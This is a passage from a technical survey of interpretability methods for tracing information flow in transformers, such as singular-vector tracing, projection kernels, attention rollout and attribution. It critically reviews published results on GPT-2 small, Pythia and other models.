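Observing which directions are in use on real prompts can reduce the dependence on a known circuit. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, do this with singular vector tracing, which needs one forward pass per prompt. They split the QK matrix of the head that reads, whereas Merullo and colleagues had mainly split the OV matrix of the head that writes.

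If x is the stream vector at the current position and y is the one at the position under attention, the attention score before the softmax is a sum of 64 terms:

xᵀ W_QK y = Σ_k (x · u_k) σ_k (v_k · y)

Here u_k and v_k are the singular vectors on the query and key sides. A term is large only if x has a large component along u_k and y has one along v_k. A trace then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a head that puts more than half its attention on one token. The method ignores attention to the first token of the prompt, where heads often put their attention when they have nothing useful to move.
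2. Separate signal from noise. The noise is the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and the remaining terms are the signal. Suppose, for example, that the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1 and count as noise, while 9 and 6 are the signal. Their sum, 15, is close to the full score of 14.
3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions at the two positions.
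4. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads whose contributions add up to at least 70 per cent of the total, and repeat the process from each of them.

Franco and Crovella ran the model, so they could also divide each contribution by the scaling factor that layer normalisation applied to that token. A score computed from weights alone cannot include this factor.

Heads typically had 20 or fewer signal terms, and often only two or three. The number varied with the head's function. Attention in previous-token head 4.11 depended mainly on one direction, while S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, as expected for a head that detects whether two tokens are identical.

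Franco and Crovella ran the trace on 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers. To compare it with the published circuit, they kept only the connections that appeared more than 170 times, which left 21 heads. Of the 26 heads in the published circuit, 16 could have appeared in a backward trace from the name movers, and 11 of them did. This gives a precision of 0.52 (11 of 21) and a recall of 0.69 (11 of 16).

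These figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. If the counts include the three name movers, as seems likely from the total of 16, the trace itself found 18 heads, including 8 of the other 13 published ones. But some of the ten unpublished heads may be real circuit members that path patching missed. One of these, head 2.8, attends to the verb and feeds both a previous-token head and an S-inhibition head.

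Franco and Crovella also tested individual connections by subtracting the signal directions from an earlier head's output. In almost every case, the model did worse at the task, and it did better when they doubled the signal instead. Exceptions included connections into name mover 9.6, where removing the signal lowered the head's attention to its target but improved the model's answer. The edits were tiny, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the stream before and after. A trace that used the whole stream vectors instead of the signal directions missed most of the published circuit.

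This makes the trace more reliable but less general. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant singular vectors depend on the input, and that a head uses an entirely different set when it is not attending strongly to any token. The candidate directions come from the weights, but the selection among them is local to each input.

### Why singular vectors might match features

The singular value decomposition is mathematically convenient, but a network need not organise its signals along the singular vectors. These vectors also depend on the units of the residual stream, because stretching the stream changes both them and the composition score. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when this alignment should occur.

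A toy model with one attention head stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head was trained to attend whenever one chosen feature appeared in the query and another in the key. After training, its top pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. This match is provably exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. If they are spread unevenly, the singular vectors tilt by an amount that depends on the correlations between features. With unevenness close to the highest level estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the singular vectors and the features was still above 0.75.

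They concede that nobody can establish the match conclusively in real models without already knowing how the model represents the feature, so they tested a consequence of the match. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few terms should account for most of a head's attention. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, one to four terms were typically enough by the end of training. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, so a few dominant singular values could not have caused it. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. These results support using singular vectors as candidate directions, but a few large terms do not prove that each direction represents one interpretable property.

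### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used the same decomposition to find out how much of GPT-2 small a task needs. They split the QK, OV and MLP matrices into singular directions and gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to keep predictions close to the original model's while using as few directions as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a weight of 0 received its input from an altered prompt, much as in patching.

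On the IOI task, the reduced model kept about 9 per cent of the directions and agreed with the full model's prediction 77 per cent of the time. On a task about gendered pronouns, it kept about 3 per cent and agreed 86 per cent of the time. On a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one, it kept about 5 per cent and agreed only 33 per cent of the time. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the pruning had minimal impact on performance.

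The directions within a head also appeared to have different functions. In name mover 9.6, one direction separated names from words for actions, another responded strongly to names, and the strongest responded almost only to the first token of the text. A score that treats this head as a single unit would mix all three. Ahmad and colleagues inferred these roles mostly from activations, and they acknowledge that the causal role of each direction is unsettled. Their weights are also specific to a task, so the selected directions describe only what GPT-2 small uses for IOI sentences.

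### Larger models

Evidence for channels found from weights alone remains limited to small models. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to locate an inhibition head in Pythia-160M, then found one dominant part in it, 6.6.2. Inhibition grew stronger when they added this part to earlier training checkpoints and weaker when they subtracted it.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A head then has no single QK matrix that applies at every distance between tokens, so Merullo and colleagues could not compute query or key composition scores for these models.

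*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) goes further by using activations as well as weights. It looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, without which a head would not have attended to a given token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a revised version, ACC++, which considers every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction, and removes the most influential ones until the head's attention falls below a threshold. ACC++ also moves the rotation from the QK matrix to the token vectors, so that each head again has a single matrix. The rotation still depends on position, so this approach is better suited to tracing a particular prompt than to computing a score from weights alone.

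ACC++ worked on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B. Most connections in the traces used only one singular direction. For IOI prompts in Gemma, the average trace had 215 connections, down from 7,086 with the 2025 method. Narrow channels therefore occur in a model with about two billion parameters, well over ten times as many as GPT-2 small. But ACC++ stops removing signals once attention has fallen far enough, so it may leave out weaker directions that also contribute. It does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

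The channels were harder to interpret in Gemma, the largest of the three models. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted the texts that activated the signal better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so this is weak evidence that interpretability falls with size.

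Even in GPT-2 small, the inputs to head 9.9 varied with the prompt. When the correct name came second, the head received signals that the language model writing the descriptions had labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the signals had more general descriptions about repeated structure, and their combined direction had a negative cosine similarity with the combined direction in the other case. Franco and colleagues interpret this as two different mechanisms feeding the same head. Part of the difference could also come from a single channel with opposite signs, since Merullo and colleagues found that the sign along an inhibition direction determines which name the model avoids.

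## Measuring connections by the overlap of directions

Correlation-like measures leave out the strengths that affect a composition score and compare only directions.

The simplest measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If one neuron writes along (2, 0) and another reads along (3, 4), the virtual weight between them is the dot product, 6, and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling either vector doubles the virtual weight but leaves the cosine unchanged.

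A head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to 64 directions at once, so comparing two heads means comparing two subspaces. Principal angles extend the cosine to this case:

1. Pick one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between the two is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle.
2. Pick another pair in the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. This gives the second angle.
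3. Continue until the dimensions run out, which for two such heads gives 64 angles.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, turned these angles into a score for pairs of heads. For two m-dimensional subspaces, the projection kernel is

PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ_m

The kernel runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to m, when they coincide. Two planes in ordinary space that meet at 60 degrees share a line, so their angles are 0 and 60 degrees and the kernel is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If each subspace is spanned by some of the axes from a single perpendicular set, the kernel is the number of axes they share.

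PK can be computed without a search. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, and PK = ‖UᵀU′‖². For a query connection, U spans the directions that the earlier head's W_O writes to, and U′ spans those that the later head's W_Q reads from. For key and value connections, W_K and W_V replace W_Q.

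### Relation to the composition score

The projection kernel is a composition score with every strength set to 1. Let P and P′ be the projection matrices of the two subspaces, which keep the part of a vector inside the subspace and delete the rest. Then

PK = (m × CS(P′, P))²

where CS is the composition score. In other words, the kernel is the plain sum of the 4,096 cos² θ_ij terms that the squared composition score weights by strength. Two heads with equally strong directions and perfect overlap, which had a composition score of only 0.125, get the maximum kernel of 64.

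Removing the weights makes a large difference at the top of the ranking. In the GPT-2 small pairs with the highest composition scores, between ten and a hundred of the 4,096 terms typically made up most of the total, whereas the kernel's terms decreased gradually. Over all pairs of heads, the two scores had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent by either score, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop results from the selection itself, which excludes every pair that is low on both scores. The choice of score still matters, because researchers usually look only at the top pairs.

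The kernel also works for models with rotary position embeddings, for which Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key composition scores. The rotation acts on a query after W_Q produces it, so it does not change the subspace that the head reads from.

However, the kernel still depends on how the axes of the residual stream are scaled. Yamagiwa and colleagues criticise the composition score because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two heads changes it, but this can change the kernel too. Suppose one head writes along (1, 1) and another reads along (1, 1), which gives a kernel of 1. If we shrink the first axis tenfold and adjust the reading head to compensate, the writing direction becomes (0.1, 1) and the reading direction (10, 1). The later head receives the same signal, but the kernel drops to 0.04.

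### The chance level

Unrelated subspaces also overlap. Yamagiwa and colleagues illustrate the expected amount with boxes and balls. Put red balls in 64 of 768 boxes at random, then independently put blue balls in 64 boxes. Each box gets both colours with probability (64/768)², or 1/144, so on average 768/144 = 5.33 boxes do. The average kernel of two random 64-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions is the same, m²/d. Its variance is approximately

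2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for GPT-2 small. A normal distribution with this mean and variance fitted 100,000 simulated pairs closely.

By this standard, a kernel of 6 would be about six standard deviations above chance, but Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the distribution as a significance test, because it describes randomly oriented subspaces and those of trained heads are not random. When they compared weights of the same type, such as the queries of one head with the queries of another, the average kernel was 7.65. This is more than 20 standard deviations above chance, so even an average pair would count as significant. Comparisons of value weights with the output weights of later heads came closest to the random distribution, but their spread was still visibly different. The paper recommends building a baseline from the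 observed weights.

The random distribution is more useful for comparing types of connection. The overlap between output weights and the query, key and value weights of later heads differed clearly from chance. The difference was much smaller in most comparisons where no signal could pass directly. This suggests that earlier heads, as a group, tend to write to the directions that later heads read from, but it does not identify which pairs communicate.

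### Tests on heads with known roles

In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, the kernel was large for only two key connections, which ran from the two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of these, and it was also relatively high for many other pairs.

For a harder test on GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of its 144 heads with roles from the IOI circuit. They started from the published list and added heads that behaved like previous-token or induction heads on repeated random tokens. They then ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the labelled heads appeared near the top.

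Their summary figure, PR-AUC, is the area under the curve of precision (the share of listed heads that have a label) against recall (the share of labelled heads found so far). A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels. They compared the kernel with the composition score and three other measures:

- Simple-CS applies the composition score's formula directly to the output weights of one head and the query, key or value weights of the other.
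- Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) subtracts the mean from a head's 64 weight vectors and compares the dot products among them with those among the other head's vectors.
- Procrustes similarity rotates one weight matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and scores how little distance remains.

| Measure | GPT-2 small, queries | GPT-2 small, keys | GPT-2 small, values | GPT-2 small, average | BLOOM-560M, average | Qwen2-0.5B, average |
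|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simple-CS | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The kernel had the best average in all three models, and in GPT-2 small the composition score did little better than a random ranking. However, three of the other measures beat the kernel on value connections in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2-0.5B, Simple-CS slightly beat it on key connections, as did the composition score on value connections.

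These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test counts heads rather than connections. A high-scoring pair of labelled heads improves the result even if the two heads never communicate. If an earlier head writes only to one set of 64 axes and a later head reads only from a separate set, nothing can pass between them and the kernel is 0. CKA and Procrustes similarity can still be 1, because neither changes when one head's directions rotate relative to the other's. Their good results on value connections must therefore have another cause, probably that their top-scoring pairs cluster in the late layers, where the name movers and their backups are.

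The results are similar for the top 20 connections of each type (query, key and value). Of these 60 connections, 18 joined two labelled heads under the kernel, 3 under the composition score and 22 under CKA, compared with about 4 for a random choice. After a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights without altering the model's output, the kernel's count fell from 18 to 17 and the composition score's from 3 to 0.

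The top connections are better evidence for the kernel because they agree with the known circuits. They include query connections from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers, and key connections from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads.

Overlap can also group heads that do the same job. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the key weights of all heads with one another and tested whether pairs of induction heads ranked highly. Only 15 of the 10,296 pairs were of this kind, yet the kernel reached a PR-AUC of 0.685, compared with 0.066 for the composition score. Induction heads therefore seem to read their keys from similar subspaces. For previous-token heads, the composition score did better on average across the four types of weight.

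### From the wiring diagram to head 4.7

When Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top connections as a wiring diagram, head 4.7 (L4H7 in their notation) stood out as a hub. Many earlier heads overlapped strongly with its value weights, and its output weights overlapped strongly with the inputs of many later heads.

To measure this, they found the later head whose value weights overlapped most with each earlier head's output, and added that overlap to the later head's total. Head 4.7 had the largest total in the model. In a similar calculation for outputs, it ranked first for key connections and third for query and value connections. They did not correct these totals for the number of possible partners a head has, which depends on its layer.

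They guessed from this pattern that head 4.7 is an identity head, which attends to its own position and passes on what it reads there. They tested this by running the model on repeated random tokens and averaging each head's attention to its own position. Head 4.7 scored 0.358, the sixth highest of the 144 heads, and most of the others near the top were in the first two layers. This supports the guess, but head 0.3 scored 0.966, so 4.7 is a much less pure example.

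Whether later heads depend on head 4.7 is unknown. The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the head's contribution from the stream's. The head might move information from directions where earlier heads write to directions where later heads read, which the stream cannot do. Testing that would require removing the head or changing its output.

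They also tried to infer what heads do from their subspaces, by finding the tokens whose output vectors lie closest to each subspace. Head 9.4 matched personal pronouns, and backup name mover 10.6 matched many words about politics. But the tokens that the heads promoted on ordinary web text had no meaningful interpretation, so knowing which directions a head can write to was not enough to tell what it writes.

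### Connections that the kernel misses

Even with 30 connections of each type, the wiring diagram lacked some links in the published IOI circuit. The outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads had little overlap with the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate-token and induction heads act mainly through the S-inhibition heads' values, but the top 20 value connections did not include those links either. Only one of those 20, from name mover 10.0 to backup name mover 11.3, joined two labelled heads.

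Narrow channels are a likely reason. If two otherwise random heads share one perfectly aligned direction, their expected kernel rises only from 5.33 to about 6.2, below the average of 7.65 for trained weights of the same type. The composition score has the same problem.

Grouped-query attention, which Qwen2-0.5B and many recent models use, causes a different problem because several heads share one set of key and value weights. An earlier head therefore has the same key and value overlap with every head in the group. This produced so many ties in the hub scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2-0.5B out of that analysis. They only tested models with fewer than a billion parameters, and their method leaves out MLP layers.

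### The cost of ignoring strength

A direction that a head barely uses counts as much in the kernel as its strongest one. Suppose a head writes along one axis with strength 1 and along another with strength 0.001, and a later head reads from both. The kernel is 2. If the weaker strength falls to exactly zero, the later head receives almost the same signal, but the kernel drops to 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the weight matrices in GPT-2 small mostly have 64 independent directions, which is an assumption behind the kernel, but some of these directions could be too weak to matter.

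However, weighting directions by strength can favour the wrong ones, as it would in the S-inhibition heads. Weighting all directions equally avoids this, but there is no reason to expect a network to use them all equally.

The right weighting of directions depends on what passes through the network. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the typical size of its output when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Vectors in a residual stream lie more along some directions than others, and neither the composition score nor the kernel accounts for this. Both also discard signs.

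### Shortcuts in medical image classifiers

Comparing directions can also help show whether two predictions rely on the same information. Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026) used this in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* to look for shortcuts in classifiers of ultrasound images. A classifier takes a shortcut if, for example, it guesses the diagnosis from the scanner that produced the image. The scanner may be detectable in the network's internal representation even if the predicted diagnosis does not depend on it, so detecting it there does not show that the classifier takes the shortcut.

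The last layer of such a classifier has one weight vector for each diagnosis. Wong and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained a separate last layer to predict the scanner from the same representation. They projected both sets of weight vectors onto the main directions in which the representation varies, then computed the cosines between the two sets. Because of the projection, the method needs a dataset as well as the weights. For unrelated tasks, the cosines clustered narrowly around zero.

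*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* tested the method by deliberately creating a shortcut. The task was to identify which of four standard views of a fetus an image showed. In a balanced dataset, each of three scanners supplied 300 images of each view. In a biased one, most images of each view came from a single scanner. The cosines between views and scanners stayed near zero on the balanced data and rose on the biased data, most clearly when one network learned both tasks together. The paper notes that a high cosine does not show whether the network is using the scanner to predict the view or the view to predict the scanner.

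Wong and colleagues then examined an existing model that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. Its weight vector for premature birth had a moderate cosine with the vector for cervical length, an established sign of risk, and only a weak one with the vector for scanner type. The cosine with birth weight was high, but they call that value "functionally meaningless" because the added layer could hardly predict birth weight. A cosine can be high in such a case because it compares only the two weight vectors and doesn't measure how well either one predicts.

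A low cosine does not rule out a shortcut, though they also argue that it does. Suppose that changing the scanner shifts the representation by (1, 1), the scanner layer reads along (1, 0) and the diagnosis layer reads along (0, 1). The cosine between the two reading directions is zero, but changing the scanner still changes the diagnosis score by 1. The cosine doesn't measure how the representation shifts when the scanner changes.

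### Matching features across layers

Cosine similarity can also compare single features, which are finer units than whole heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched features by the cosine between their decoder vectors, without running the model on any text. They compared features of the residual stream, attention layers and MLP layers, and joined the matches into "flow graphs" that trace where a feature first appears, how it changes and where it vanishes. They also used the graphs to steer a model's output, and report better results from changing related features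 in several layers at once.

Two features with a high cosine similarity have similar directions, possibly because one produces the other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested this by ablation in Pythia-160M. They studied sets of three features: one already in the residual stream, one that an MLP layer adds, and a target feature in the stream after that layer. They removed the MLP's feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

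High cosines predicted strong effects fairly reliably. When the MLP's feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, removing the MLP's feature had a strong effect on the target in 70.2 per cent of cases. But in 88.0 per cent of the 38,125 strong effects found, the target's cosines with both of the other features were below 0.7, and in 62.1 per cent both were below 0.4.

Comparing decoder vectors by cosine can miss an effect when two features together activate a third that neither resembles. It also does not capture the effects that features already in the stream can have through the MLP's nonlinear function. In 91.9 per cent of cases in a smaller experiment on the highest-ranked pairs, removing a feature from the stream strongly changed the feature that the MLP added.

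The 88 per cent figure may be too high for connections in general. Droste and colleagues ranked their candidates by how much the first two features together predicted the target beyond what each predicted separately, which favours combinations that a pairwise cosine would miss. In Gemma-3-4B, a larger model, the corresponding figure was 53.6 per cent, from a test of only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. A list of the same length ranked by the cosine between the MLP's feature and the target recovered 68.2 per cent of the strong effects there. Droste and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

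In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the features of each layer to predict those of the next, working backwards from the output, instead of matching features after training. In eight language models, this gave closer correspondence between neighbouring layers than comparable methods did. Because the training directly rewards that correspondence, the closer match is not by itself evidence that the original model passes information along the same links. Kaneko and colleagues also used ablation to test the effects of the features.

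## Tracing flow through norms and statistics of activity

Researchers can find which directions of the residual stream a model uses by running it on text and measuring its activity. These measurements also reflect where the heads attended, how much layer normalisation shrank each contribution and which neurons were active, all of which depend on the input. But the results describe the model's activity only on the inputs tested.

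### The size of what a head moves

Early studies of transformers often looked only at attention weights, the proportions that a head assigns to the positions it attends to. (The model computes these anew for each text, so they are not weights in the sense of trained parameters.) Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that they are only half of the story. A head's output at position i is

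y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = W_O (W_V x + b_V)

Here α_ij is the attention weight on position j, x_j is the vector at that position, and b_V is a constant. Apart from the constant, f is multiplication by the head's OV matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the contribution of position j by the norm ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, because a large attention weight on a tiny vector adds very little to the head's output.

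Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a full stop, which f turns into (0.1, 0), and 0.1 to the word "river", which f turns into (3, 4). The contributions are (0.09, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), with norms of 0.09 and 0.5. The full stop gets nine times as much attention as "river" but contributes less than a fifth as much.

The same pattern appears in BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that reads a passage in both directions. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads attend to it heavily. For this token, the attention weight and the norm of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to come with small norms and the contribution was small. This supports an earlier guess that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to move. BERT also seemed to discount common words through f rather than through attention. Rarer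 words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency.

Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model's attention to match German words with their English translations, then compared the matches with a human reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with norms. The layer with the largest norms was the most accurate when they matched each German word with the English word the model had just read in. When they instead used the word the model was about to produce, the layer with the largest norms had an error rate of 83.0 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent for the best layer.

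Norms can also overstate contributions that cancel. If two positions contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has a norm of 1, but their sum is zero. The analysis covers one attention layer at a time, so it does not trace a signal through the whole network.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

After a few layers, the vector at each position contains information from many tokens, so attending to the fifth position is no longer the same as attending to the fifth word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix, W. To account for the residual stream, they replace W with

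A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old vector at the same position.

Attention rollout multiplies the matrices A of successive layers, which is the same as multiplying the proportions along each path from an input token to a later position and adding up the products. Attention flow treats each proportion as the capacity of a pipe, so a single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. It then computes the most that could pass between the later position and the token across all paths.

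Suppose a model has two layers and two input tokens, and the first position attends only to itself. The second position gives the first 0.4 of its attention in layer one and 0.8 in layer two. The correction for the residual stream halves these to 0.2 and 0.4. Rollout assigns the first token 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of the final vector at the second position, and the second token 0.48. Attention flow gives the first token 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and it also gives the second token 0.6. These values need not add up to one, because attention flow computes the maximum flow for each token separately.

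Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage over raw attention nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which they trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. For that model they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, and all three correlations were below 0.15.

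Both methods leave out the value and output weights, so they share the problem Kobayashi and colleagues found with raw attention. They also ignore what MLP layers compute. The equal split between attention and the residual stream is another simplification. If an attention layer adds a vector a hundredth as long as the one already in the stream, it still gets half of the credit for the result. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods are biased towards the first tokens in models like GPT-2, where positions can attend only to earlier ones.

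Later work identified more problems with rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it produces the same map whichever answer the model favours. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) says that rollout's maps can be noisy and diffuse, and that the method may work poorly in deep models with long texts.

*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examined a model that estimates a person's pulse from video, with each position attending to only a few others. About 48 per cent of the weight that rollout assigned between different positions went to pairs whose direct connection the model had masked out. Scaling each token by how much the value weights lengthen or shorten it, much as in the norm analysis, made the maps cover more of the skin in all 141 video clips. Greater coverage makes the maps more plausible to a human viewer,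 but it doesn't establish whether they identify what the model uses.

Researchers still use attention graphs for narrower purposes. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li et al., 2026) uses one to find the tokens in a written solution that matter most to the final answer, so that reinforcement learning can give them more weight. Its method, FlowTracer, calculates how much of each token's influence reaches the answer, then rescales the connections so that only this part counts. If a token passes 0.6 to a phrase that doesn't influence the answer and 0.2 to one that does, the second connection gets all of the flow.

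The researchers tested FlowTracer on school-level mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. They blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens and let the model regenerate its solution. The answer changed in 45.9 per cent of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5 per cent for random tokens and 14.9 per cent for those with the least. This is good evidence that the flow scores identify influential tokens. But the experiment did not compare high-flow tokens with the tokens that receive the most direct attention, so it is unclear how much tracing the longer paths adds.

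### Measuring contributions to each sum

More recent methods use the vectors that each part of the model adds to the stream. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start at the final position and work backwards, keeping only connections whose importance exceeds a threshold. The graph includes the residual stream and treats each MLP layer as a single connection. If a vector y is the sum of several parts, the importance of part z is proportional to

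max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. The closer a part is to the total, the more important it is.

This measure handles contributions that cancel. If the parts are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two cancel and the third gets all of the importance. But the measure also gives no importance to a part that only removes something from the stream. If the parts are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), their sum is (2, 0), and the second part scores zero even though the sum would be 50% larger without it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that erase earlier contributions, and this measure could miss them.

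On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, most heads in the routes came from the published circuit, but several others were active on almost every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. Analyzing 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. *The Same But Different* (2024) used the routes alongside path patching and noted that the routes need no matched pairs of prompts but tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components.

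Other methods distribute a score backwards through the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout and relevance propagation as standard attribution methods for transformers. Relevance propagation passes the output's score back through attention and MLP layers, keeping the total the same at every layer, but it needs a separate rule for each kind of operation. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) avoids these separate rules by using layer-wise integrated gradients.

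Integrated gradients divide a change in a function's output among its inputs as the inputs move in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. The method measures how sensitive the output is to each input at each point on the line and adds up the effects. If the function is the product of two inputs and they move from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the output rises by 6 and each input gets credit for 3. The credits always add up to the total change, but they depend on the baseline. Starting from (1, 0), the output also rises by 6, but the first input gets 1.5 and the second 4.5.

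Suzuki and colleagues applied this separately to the two stages of each BERT layer. For the first stage, they computed each token's share of the credit for a head's output, and for the second, each head's share of the credit for the layer's output. Multiplying these shares and summing over heads gives each token's share for the layer as a whole. On 1,700 sentences, they compared these token shares with those from applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once.

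With the receiving token's embedding as the baseline, the average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214, about what would result from moving 15 per cent of the credit from one token to another. With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the baseline also changes the scale. The distance is probably larger partly because the two-stage calculation leaves out the credit a token gets when its own vector passes along the residual stream. With the embedding baseline, that credit is zero in both calculations.

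Unlike rollout and the norm analysis, the method covers MLP layers, but the published test does not go beyond a single layer. Agreement between the two calculations means the attribution is consistent, but Suzuki and colleagues did not intervene on the model to see whether the credited tokens have the predicted effects.

### Mutual information between neurons

Another approach drops vectors altogether and asks how well one can predict one neuron's activity from another's. Mutual information measures this in Shannon's sense:

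I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If X is a fair coin toss and Y always matches it, the mutual information is 1 bit. Stretching the axes of the residual stream can change composition scores and projection kernels, but rescaling a neuron's activity doesn't change its mutual information with other variables.

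*On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt et al., 2019) introduces Neural Information Flow, which maps a whole network by estimating the mutual information between neurons in consecutive layers. To score an input's importance for an output, the method multiplies these estimates along each path from the input to the output and sums the products over all paths.

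This multiplication assumes that information can be chained from one connection to the next, which is not true in general. Suppose a neuron's activity encodes two independent coin tosses, A and B, and the output depends only on B. The neuron shares 1 bit with A and 1 bit with the output, so the path from A to the output scores 1 × 1 = 1, even though the output contains no information about A.

The experiments were small. Davis and colleagues mapped networks for classifying irises and banknotes and found that they could remove some weights with little loss of accuracy, but some of these weights belonged to neurons with zero activation, which contribute nothing anyway. They also compared their importance scores for handwritten digits with the raw mutual information between input and output, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. The statistic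 was 1.0 for their method and 0.25 for integrated gradients, an existing method. They concluded that their method was the closest match, but a higher value means a worse match.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate from samples. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concluded that estimation errors explained why earlier studies, which had sorted neurons' outputs into bins, reported that the information in a layer rose and fell during training. Attribution graphs, information flow routes and the ACC++ traces of Franco and colleagues avoid the problem because they calculate contributions directly from a model's weights and activations.

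### Can information flow predict the effect of pruning?

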